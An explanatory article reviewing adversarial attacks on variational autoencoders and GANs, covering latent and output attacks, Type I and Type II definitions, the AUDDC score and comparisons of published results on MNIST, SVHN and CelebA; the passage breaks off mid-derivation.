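# Adversarial attacks on autoencoders and generative models: small input changes that alter the output and large ones that do not

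## Autoencoders, GANs and what an attack on them is

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. The encoder turns the input, such as a photograph, into a short vector of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder turns that code back into a photograph, called the reconstruction. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) used codes of 20 numbers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, and codes of 100 numbers for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. Twenty numbers cannot encode 784 independent pixel values, so training has to find codes that keep whatever matters most for rebuilding the image. In the simplest case, the training loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, is the distance between the input and the reconstruction.

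In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for an input that produces a wrong output. Engineers have proposed using autoencoders to compress data, and *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) describes a hypothetical attack on such a system, in which a contract that looks harmless to the sender turns into a different contract when transmitted.

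### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder is a poor source of new images because a code picked at random may not decode to a sensible image. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which deals with this by making the code random and keeping its distribution close to a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

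For an input $x$ the encoder of a VAE gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$ of the code. The code itself is a draw from that distribution:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(z)$ is the prior and $p(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image given code $z$. (Kingma and Welling flip the sign and maximise, since the result is a lower bound on the log-probability of $x$ under the model.) The first part is the reconstruction error. If the decoder treats each pixel as normally distributed with a fixed spread, this error reduces to squared pixel error plus a constant.

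The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its definition is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z)]$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is not a true distance, because swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value. For the normal distributions of a standard VAE it has a closed form:

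$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the loss, but it carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 units. Keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. The loss therefore penalises codes that are far from the centre or very precise, while the reconstruction term favours them because they let the decoder distinguish one image from another, so every trained VAE is a compromise between the two.

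Writing the random code as $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, outside the network, so the final loss can be differentiated with respect to the encoder's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can also differentiate the output with respect to each input pixel, then shift every pixel in the most damaging direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns.

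### The generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random noise $z$ and returns an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data and not from $G$. The two play a game over one quantity:

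$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

As training proceeds, the discriminator $D$ gets better at spotting fakes, and the generator gets better at producing images that $D$ classifies as real. In theory, training ends when the generator's images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ returns ½ everywhere. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to attacks.

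The finished generator takes a random code as input, not an image, so an attacker can alter only the code.

### The attack on classifiers

The field started with image classifiers, networks that map an image to a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

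$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weight. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255. AlexNet labelled the altered images in their illustration "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while carefully chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

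Many of these altered images also misled networks with other architectures or other training data. The weakness is not limited to deep networks, since simple linear classifiers have it too, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describes the one-step method that became the standard quick attack, $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y))$. The method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The survey illustrates this with a panda that a network labels a gibbon with high confidence. The definition of an adversarial example has changed little since. *Most Convolutional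 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as a wrongly handled input $\tilde{x}$ with very small $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$.

### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a change to many pixels into one number. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit is brightened by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 and the L∞ norm is 0.1. If only one pixel is changed, from black to white, both norms are 1. The overall brightening is therefore the larger change by L2 but the smaller one by L∞.

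Root mean squared deviation (RMSD) is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so it does not grow with image size alone. In the example, it is 0.1 for the brightening and 1/28, or about 0.036, for the single-pixel change. Szegedy and colleagues used RMSD to report distortion on digits, and some later work on autoencoders uses it too.

A perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, under a stated norm. The number needs a norm because a budget of 0.1 under L∞ allows changes whose L2 size is far greater than 0.1. Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance while leaving the digit just as easy to read, and a small change concentrated on one stroke can turn a 7 into something like a 1.

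### Small changes with large effects, and the reverse

Write $G$ for the whole model: for an autoencoder, encoder followed by decoder; for a GAN, the generator alone. A Type II attack finds an $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|G(x') - G(x)\| \ge \delta, \qquad \epsilon \text{ small}, \; \delta \text{ large}$$

A Type I attack finds an $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\| \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|G(x') - G(x)\| \le \delta, \qquad \epsilon \text{ large}, \; \delta \text{ small}$$

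Earlier work on classifiers took the names Type I and Type II from the two kinds of error in statistics. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) define the Type I case with exact equality, $G(x') = G(x)$, but in their experiments they accept any output difference below a threshold. They illustrate both types with a VAE trained on digits. In the Type II case, a slightly altered "1" is still plainly a "1", but the VAE reconstructs it as a "0". In the Type I case, the input is meaningless noise, and the VAE returns a clean "1".

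The Type II attack exploits a model's excessive sensitivity to differences that should not matter, while the Type I attack exploits excessive invariance, a failure to react to differences that should matter. Sun and colleagues conclude that defences designed against the Type II attack do not help against Type I.

Some invariance is unavoidable, though. An encoder that maps 784 pixels to a few dozen numbers must give many different images nearly the same code, however it is trained. Invariance may even be useful. Denoising autoencoders, for example, are trained on noisy inputs so that they reconstruct a speckled "1" as a clean "1". A Type I result therefore requires two inputs that differ in a way the model's user would care about, not just a difference with a large norm. Pure noise that the model reconstructs as a legible digit is a fairly convincing example.

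### How these attacks differ from attacks on classifiers

A digit classifier outputs ten scores, and an attack succeeds if it raises a wrong digit's score above the others. An autoencoder for the same digits outputs 784 pixel values, or thousands for a colour photograph, and an attacker who wants a particular picture has to control them all at once. Tabacof and colleagues found that distortions of the size that mislead a classifier left an autoencoder's reconstructions essentially unchanged.

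Part of that gap comes from the last step of a classifier, which converts raw scores (logits) into probabilities. When Tabacof and colleagues plotted the probability of the wrong class against the size of the input change, it jumped suddenly. When they plotted the logit instead, the relation was close to a straight line, as it was for autoencoders. With two classes, raising the logit from −6 to −2 takes the probability from 0.2% to 12%, and raising it by the same amount again, from −2 to 2, takes it from 12% to 88%. A classifier's attacker can use that steep stretch to gain a lot of probability with little extra distortion, while an autoencoder's attacker has to add more distortion for each bit of progress towards the target.

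It is also harder to judge whether an attack worked than it is with a classifier, where the predicted label is enough. A reconstruction can be blurred, halfway between two digits, or recognisable but ugly, and there is no natural line between success and failure. Researchers have had to build scores to measure how well an attack worked.

The code of a VAE is also random, so the same input gives a slightly different reconstruction each time, and a single striking output could be due to chance. Tabacof and colleagues sampled each reconstruction 100 times and reported the average, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over 128 attacks for each point they plotted.

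Autoencoders are easier to study than classifiers in one respect, because an autoencoder's correct output is its input. A classifier's correct output comes from a human label, and people may disagree about the right label for a heavily altered image. The reconstruction error $\|G(x') - x'\|$ needs no labels and reveals both kinds of attack. After a Type II attack, $x'$ still looks like $x$ but the output does not. After a Type I attack, the output still looks like $x$ although $x'$ no longer does. If a "1" is changed into a "0" and the reconstruction also becomes a "0", the model is working correctly and the change is not an attack. The error needs a baseline because no autoencoder copies perfectly. Before any attack, the VAEs of Sun and colleagues had reconstruction errors of 0.099 RMSD on MNIST and 0.036 on SVHN.

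### What counts as a small change to a random code

None of this applies neatly to a GAN. Its input is a noise vector with no visual appearance, so a change to it cannot meaningfully be called imperceptible. There is also no correct output for a given code $z$. If the GAN generates faces, we can only say that an image is not a plausible face, or that it differs surprisingly from the image of a neighbouring code.

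The prior gives a rough scale for judging changes to a code. A code of 512 independent standard normal numbers has a length of about √512 ≈ 23, and two independent codes lie about 32 apart. A step of length 1 is therefore small, while a step of length 32 is about as large as the distance to a new random code. Sampling would almost never produce a code of length 100, so a bad image from such a code is weak evidence of a flaw in the generator. Within the normal range, it is reasonable to expect the output to change smoothly. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between codes, the digits changed gradually from one into another.

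A large change to a GAN's input can leave its output the same because training failed. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", a training failure in which the generator maps too many codes to the same image. Any two of those codes would satisfy the formula for a Type I attack and would be easy to find. A Type I result on a GAN is more meaningful if the generator otherwise produces varied images and the two codes would normally give clearly different ones.

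### What the attacker aims at, and where

An attack can be untargeted, meant to cause any large error, or targeted, meant to produce one chosen output, such as a particular other digit. Most early work on autoencoders uses targeted attacks, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues give their two main forms. In both, $d$ is the change to the input, $x + d$ must remain a valid image, and the constant $C$ sets the penalty on distortion.

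An output attack compares what the decoder returns with the target image $x_t$:

$$\min_d \; \Delta(G(x+d),\, x_t) + C\|d\|$$

A latent attack stops halfway and compares codes:

$$\min_d \; \Delta(\mathrm{encoder}(x+d),\, \mathrm{encoder}(x_t)) + C\|d\|$$

The latent attack relies on the fact that the decoder's only input is the code, so an altered image with the target's code produces the target's reconstruction. The distance $\Delta$ between two outputs is usually the L2 norm, but a VAE's encoder outputs distributions, and for those Tabacof and colleagues found that the KL divergence worked better. Neither formula contains a fixed budget. With a large $C$, the attack barely changes the image and stays far from the target. With $C = 0$, it ignores distortion, so the attacker has to choose a value in between or try many. The alternative is to cap $\|d\|$ at a budget and do as much damage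 as possible within it.

A direct code attack skips the encoder and changes $z$ itself. Of the three attacks, only this one applies to a bare GAN generator. Against an autoencoder, it requires access to the code, for example during transmission. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) defines the untargeted version for VAEs as a code within a small Euclidean distance of the original that makes the decoder collapse. Collapse here includes both ruined reconstructions and batches of samples that all look alike. For the targeted version, the paper uses an entirely black image as the target.

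Using a generative model to attack a classifier is different from attacking the generative model itself. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) adjust codes of the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion until the decoded pictures mislead image classifiers. The VAE is the attacker's tool and works as intended.

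## Images that a variational autoencoder reconstructs as something else

Two people who exchange many pictures can save bandwidth by sharing a VAE. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, used this arrangement to explain why someone would attack an autoencoder. Their attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot change the transmitted bytes. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, altered in a way the sender does not notice. When the sender passes it on, the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, for example a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

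Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe a variation on this scenario in which a contract changes in transmission. The same thing can happen when someone compresses images for storage and opens them later. Kos and colleagues mention a surveillance system that compresses its video before other software analyses it, where an attacker could choose what that software analyses. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that some defences for image classifiers, such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, use a generative model to remove adversarial changes from each input, and that attackers may be able to target that model too.

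The scenario only works if the VAE can produce the picture the attacker wants, and Kos and colleagues assume that it normally reconstructs such pictures well. A VAE trained only on kittens has no code for a written payment request, so their example would need a model trained on both. In their experiments, a digit becomes another digit and a face becomes another face. The attacker needs little data, though, and a single picture of the target can be enough.

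Tabacof and colleagues worked on the problem at the same time, and their paper came out shortly after the early drafts by Kos and colleagues. Both groups built on Sabour and colleagues' 2015 attack on classifiers, which alters one image until a hidden layer of the network has nearly the same values as it has for another image.

### Three losses and one optimisation

Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained with an added GAN discriminator, so the decoder learns to make reconstructions that look real instead of only matching pixels. It reconstructs images better than a plain VAE, and most of the published results are for this model. After training, it is still an encoder followed by a decoder, so the same attacks apply to both models.

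All three of their attacks solve the same problem:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \lambda\, L(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

Here $L$ is the L2 distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x^*$, and $\mathcal{L}$, the only part that differs between the attacks, measures how far the attack is from its goal. The constant $\lambda$ controls the penalty for changing the input, like the constant $C$ in the previous section. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, updates the pixels of $x^*$ for 1,000 steps while the network's weights stay fixed.

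For the **classifier attack**, the attacker trains a small classifier to predict a label from the latent code. This classifier reached 98.05% accuracy on MNIST. $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, so the attacker can use the many existing methods for attacking classifiers. But the attack only has to produce a code that the classifier assigns to that label. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier was sometimes confident about codes far from those of any training image, and the decoder could not turn such codes into a plausible picture.

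The **VAE-loss attack** is a form of output attack. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once, and takes the loss that trained the VAE. In that loss the attacker replaces the usual comparison of input and reconstruction with a comparison of two reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x^*) = \text{error}(\hat{x}^*, \hat{x}_t) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z))$$

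Aiming at $\hat{x}_t$ instead of $x_t$ makes sense because the model cannot reproduce $x_t$ exactly. The KL term stays in the loss and penalises codes far from the prior, where the decoder has had little training. This attack is slow because every optimisation step runs the decoder.

The **latent attack** compares codes and leaves the decoder out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}(x^*) = \|z_t - \mathrm{encoder}(x^*)\|_2, \qquad z_t = \mathrm{encoder}(x_t)$$

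Kos and colleagues also used the average code of all training images of a digit as the target, instead of the code of a single image. An attacker who wants a digit with thin strokes or a certain slant, but has no such image, could average the codes of several images that come close.

They also tried an untargeted latent attack, which pushes the code as far as possible from where it started. It usually failed to produce a reasonable image, because the distance between codes can always grow and the optimiser keeps distorting the input to increase it. Capping the input change removes this problem. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) maximises the same distance under a fixed cap to attack the autoencoders that some detectors of AI-generated images rely on.

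The long optimisation appears to be necessary. Kos and colleagues also tried the one-step sign method, the standard quick attack on classifiers, with the VAE loss and no target. Out of 100 digits, none of the VAE's reconstructions changed class, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did.

### Matching whole distributions

The encoder of a VAE returns a distribution, and the latent attack of Kos and colleagues uses only its mean. Tabacof and colleagues compared the full distributions with the KL divergence. If the altered image has means $\mu_a$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$, and the target has $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, the divergence is

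$$\mathrm{KL}(q_a\|q_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left( \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} \right)$$

The KL divergence differs from the L2 distance mainly in that it divides by $\sigma_{t,j}^2$. If the two standard deviations agree and one mean is off by 1, the error adds 0.5 to the divergence when the target's standard deviation in that coordinate is 1, and 50 when it is 0.1. The L2 distance is the same in both cases. A coordinate with a wide distribution is noisy, so the decoder has learned not to depend on its exact value, while a narrow one usually carries detail about the image. Minimizing the KL divergence therefore focuses the attack on the coordinates that matter for the reconstruction, which may be why it worked better than the L2 distance on VAEs. For ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are single points, the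 L2 distance worked well enough.

*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) later used a similar strategy against hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of codes, and the attack also succeeded.

Tabacof and colleagues studied how much the input must change to bring the output closer to the target. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair with 100 values of $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. They rescaled the input distortion so that 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the distance between the original and the target. They also rescaled the output's distance from the target, so that 1 is the distance before the attack and 0 is the distance when the model reconstructs the target itself.

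The output approached the target almost linearly as the distortion grew, although Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where a little more distortion suddenly produced the target. Once the altered image had nearly the same code as the target, more distortion brought the output no closer. This happened well before a distortion of 1, so the attack needs less distortion than pasting in the target image, but it still needs far more than an attack on a classifier. When they capped the distortion at an imperceptible level, as some attacks on classifiers do, the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the target. By tuning $C$ by hand, they found cases where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

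VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST were much harder to attack than those trained on SVHN. The kitten scenario requires a change that the sender doesn't notice and a reconstruction that convinces the receiver. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested more models and added a dataset of faces, but found no attack that achieved both.

### Checking an attack with a classifier

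An attacker who needs one good picture can look through the results and choose. To compare attacks over thousands of images, Kos and colleagues needed an automatic check, and they used the classifier from their first attack. Giving it the code of $x^*$ directly would not work, because the classifier attack changes exactly that prediction. They added what they call a reconstruction feedback loop:

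1. Encode and decode the altered image $x^*$, which gives the picture $\hat{x}^*$ that the receiver would see.
2. Encode $\hat{x}^*$ again.
3. Let the classifier predict a label $\hat{y}$ from this second code.

From the predictions for $N$ attacked images they compute two success rates:

$$AS_{\text{ignore-target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i], \qquad AS_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_t]$$

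$AS_{\text{ignore-target}}$ is the share of images whose reconstruction no longer has the original label $y_i$. $AS_{\text{target}}$ is the share whose reconstruction has the label $y_t$ that the attacker wanted. Images originally in the target class do not count.

When Kos and colleagues aimed the classifier attack at the digit 4, the classifier labelled every altered image a 4 based on the image's first code. After the loop, however, $AS_{\text{target}}$ was 0% for every starting digit. All the 7s, 8s and 9s had changed class, but most of the reconstructions looked like 5s.

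The rates do not show whether $x^*$ still looks like the original, because the loop never checks this. Among the first 12 SVHN images that Kos and colleagues attacked with a zero as the target, 11 were reconstructed as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. The rates also need labelled data, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that they show only whether the reconstruction belongs to the right class. That is not enough in the kitten scenario, where the attacker wants a particular picture.

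### What the attacks achieved on digits and house numbers

Kos and colleagues used codes of 50 numbers for MNIST and 1,024 for SVHN. They decoded the mean of each distribution; in a separate check, sampling instead made little visible difference on most examples. The distances and times here are the averages they reported. The success rates are plain averages of $AS_{\text{target}}$ over their 90 pairs of starting and target digits. For the latent and VAE-loss attacks on MNIST, the rates are from runs that used the average of a class as the target.

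| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 change | RMSD | Seconds per 1,000 images | Average $AS_{\text{target}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 3.36 | 0.120 | 277 | 22% |
| MNIST | VAE loss | 3.68 | 0.131 | 734 | 76% |
| MNIST | Latent | 2.96 | 0.105 | 236 | 78% |
| SVHN | Classifier | 1.77 | 0.032 | 274 | no effective setting found |
| SVHN | VAE loss | 2.36 | 0.043 | 895 | 3% |
| SVHN | Latent | 2.80 | 0.051 | 242 | 51% |

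None of the MNIST changes is tiny. An L2 change of 2.96 is slightly larger than the change from brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.1.

On MNIST, the latent and VAE-loss attacks are about equally successful, as Kos and colleagues say, and the latent attack needs a smaller change to the input. However, one piece of their evidence is doubtful. For single target images, they report rates for the two attacks that match to the second decimal for all 90 pairs, and they attribute this to using the same target images. Two different losses are unlikely to produce identical results on every pair, and a copying error seems more likely. The averages in the table do not depend on those figures.

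An attack's success depends heavily on the choice of target image. Kos and colleagues give two sets of results for the VAE-loss attack on MNIST with a single target image per class. When the target was a 5, the attack succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time in one set, depending on the starting digit, and between 1% and 59% in the other. The descriptions of the two sets match, so they probably used different pictures of a 5. On SVHN, the latent attack succeeded at least 90% of the time for every starting digit when the target was a 5, and at most 14% when it was an 8. Because each class had only one randomly chosen target picture, such differences may be due to the picture as much as the digit.

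The difference between the attacks is clearest on SVHN. Kos and colleagues checked 100 reconstructions from each attack by eye, with zero as the target, and counted about 85 convincing zeros for the latent attack and about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. Their classifier gave the latent attack a lower success rate for that target, between 48% and 71% depending on the starting digit.

$AS_{\text{ignore-target}}$ makes the weak VAE-loss attack on SVHN look stronger than it was. Between 29% and 34% of the zeros changed class, whichever of the other nine digits the attacker targeted. If the attack had caused those changes, the rate should have varied more with the target. The classifier probably misclassified many reconstructions even without an attack.

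On SVHN, the classifier attack had the smallest average change of the three attacks, 1.77, but Kos and colleagues tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and found none that made it effective. Distances are only worth comparing between attacks that succeed about equally often, so the low figure does not make it the best of the three. Kos and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, which penalises input changes so lightly that the penalty cannot explain why the change stayed small. A small change was probably enough to make the added classifier output the target class, after which further changes would have lowered the loss very little.

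### Is the latent attack the best?

Kos and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, contradicts their conclusion that the latent attack consistently gave the best results. They left out the classifier attack because faces have no natural classes, and they judged the other two attacks by eye after trying values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.75. The latent attack changed the input by 9.78 on average (RMSD 0.088), and most of the outputs resembled the target face well. The VAE-loss attack changed the input less, by 8.98 (RMSD 0.081), and they judged its outputs to be even better.

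The large gap on SVHN may also be partly due to the settings. Both attacks used $\lambda = 10$ there, but the two losses measure different things on different scales, so the same $\lambda$ can be a mild penalty for one and a severe one for the other. The VAE-loss attack also changed the images less than the latent attack did, and it might have been more successful with a lower $\lambda$.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by running every attack with 51 values of the constant and scoring the whole range with the AUDDC measure. Against two fairly simple VAEs, the latent attack did better on MNIST, the output attack did slightly better on CelebA, and they performed almost equally on SVHN. Against DRAW, a VAE that builds its image in steps, the output attack was far stronger when the model used 16 steps. These results make the SVHN gap with the VAE-GAN of Kos and colleagues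 weak evidence for a general rule. They do not prove that the gap came from a poor choice of $\lambda$, because the models were different.

In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues tried an output attack that only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues remark that it sounds similar to their own VAE-loss attack, which they found very successful, though their SVHN results are closer to the 2016 failure. Tabacof and Valle also co-wrote the 2018 comparison, in which output attacks worked, so the 2016 failure probably had more to do with how they ran the attack than with output attacks in general.

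Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, still called the latent attack the most effective attack known. They used it to make a standard VAE reconstruct a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman as something close to the fashion editor Anna Wintour. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found some support for the output attack. They ran untargeted attacks on several autoencoders, and an output attack was the strongest of the older methods on one VAE variant trained on CelebA face images.

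The latent attack is faster because it never runs the decoder. In the tests of Kos and colleagues, it was about three times as fast as the VAE-loss attack on MNIST and nearly four times as fast on SVHN. It is also the natural choice when other software uses the latent codes directly and nobody looks at a reconstruction. Willetts and colleagues trained a classifier on the latent codes of a standard VAE for SVHN, then attacked the VAE using target images with a different label. The classifier's accuracy fell from 72% to 15%.

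## Scoring an attack that has no clear success criterion

The success rate of an attack on an autoencoder depends on what the researcher counts as success. For example, researchers may disagree about whether an attack has succeeded if the reconstruction has moved most of the way from a "1" to a "0". The rate also depends on $C$, the penalty on input changes. Kos and colleagues used a classifier to determine success, but this checks only the class of the output.

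Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran each attack at many values of $C$ and scored the whole range of results with one number, the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC), without setting a threshold for success.

### From a plot to a score

The plot comes from Tabacof and colleagues, who drew one curve for each pair of original and target images and compared the curves by eye. Each value of $C$ gives an altered image $x_a$, and each altered image gives one point with a horizontal coordinate $h$ and a vertical coordinate $v$:

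$$h = \frac{\|x_a - x\|_2}{\|x_t - x\|_2}, \qquad v = \frac{\|G(x_a) - x_t\|_2 - \|G(x_t) - x_t\|_2}{\|G(x) - x_t\|_2 - \|G(x_t) - x_t\|_2}$$

With the rescaled distances $h$ and $v$ from the previous section, every attack starts at $(h, v) = (0, 1)$, and the attacker tries to bring $v$ down to 0 while $h$ is still small. Suppose the reconstruction of the original is 10 away from the target, the reconstruction of the target is 2 away, and the reconstruction of the attacked input is 4 away. Then $v = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$. Subtracting the 2 matters because an attack can't be expected to produce a sharper picture of the target than the model does when given the target itself.

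To get the AUDDC, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath. For the points (0, 1), (0.2, 0.3) and (1, 0), the area has two parts:

$$0.2 \times \frac{1 + 0.3}{2} + 0.8 \times \frac{0.3 + 0}{2} = 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25$$

A low AUDDC means the attack came close to the target with little distortion. Like the attack in the worked example, an attack whose curve falls in a straight line and then goes flat, as Tabacof and colleagues found, has an AUDDC of 0.25 if the curve reaches the bottom at a distortion of 0.5. But at a distortion of 0.2, the attack in the worked example has covered 70% of the way to the target and the straight-line attack only 40%. An attacker who has to stay below 0.2 to avoid notice would much prefer the former, but the AUDDC doesn't reflect this because it gives large distortions the same weight as small ones.

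Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also tried other scores, such as the slope of a line fitted to the points, but chose the area because it agreed best with their impression of how well a model resisted attack.

### The 2018 experiment

They attacked a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that paints its reconstruction on a canvas in steps. At each step, DRAW's encoder receives the input and an error image, which is the input minus the current canvas. The encoder produces a code, which the decoder uses to add to the canvas. With attention switched on, DRAW reads and paints only inside a small window at each step, 8 × 8 pixels on MNIST. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues had suggested that the feedback from the error image might make DRAW harder to attack.

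Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested DRAW with and without attention and with 1 or 16 steps, which brought the total to six model variants. They tested each variant with a small and a large code, using latent and output attacks on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, which gave 72 combinations. For each combination, they attacked 20 randomly chosen image pairs at 51 values of $C$ and averaged 128 attacks for each pair and value, running more than nine million attacks in total. They used L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser that keeps every pixel within its valid range.

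The table gives the average AUDDC times 100 over both code sizes. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 6 points to either side.

| Model | MNIST, latent | MNIST, output | SVHN, latent | SVHN, output | CelebA, latent | CelebA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 | 56 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW without attention, 1 step | 27 | 38 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
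| DRAW with attention, 1 step | 35 | 48 | 27 | 27 | 36 | 35 |
| DRAW without attention, 16 steps | 71 | 29 | 74 | 21 | 81 | 29 |
| DRAW with attention, 16 steps | 91 | 69 | 96 | 34 | 97 | 40 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW was much more resistant than the other models, and that both its repeated steps and its attention mechanism contributed. Their results for latent attacks fit that conclusion well, but their results for output attacks fit it only partly. Under output attacks, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 16 barely changed the average score without attention, from 27 to 26. With attention, the score rose from 37 to 47, mostly because of MNIST.

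An attacker can try both attacks and keep the better result, so the lower of a model's two scores is the one that matters. For DRAW with attention and 16 steps, the lower scores are 69, 34 and 40 on the three datasets, compared with 35, 18 and 24 for the convolutional VAE. DRAW's advantage is far smaller on these scores than on its higher ones, which range from 91 to 97. DRAW without attention loses nearly all its advantage over the fully connected VAE. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report an overall score of 71 for DRAW with attention and 16 steps, but this averages the two attacks, so the weaker attack's failures raise it.

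### Why a score far above 50 is suspicious

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues read a score close to 1 (100 in the table) as strong resistance. But an attacker could not mislead an autoencoder that returned every input exactly, and it would still score only 0.5. The best the attacker could do is move the input straight towards the target. When the input has moved 30% of the way, $h$ is 0.3 and $v$ is 0.7, and the whole curve is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

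Real autoencoders are imperfect, but the same simple attack is available against them. The attacker blends the two images, $x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,x_t$, and raises $s$ from 0 to 1. This needs no gradients and no optimiser. If the model reconstructs each blend as the same blend of its two reconstructions, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|G(x_s) - x_t\| \le (1-s)\,\|G(x) - x_t\| + s\,\|G(x_t) - x_t\|$$

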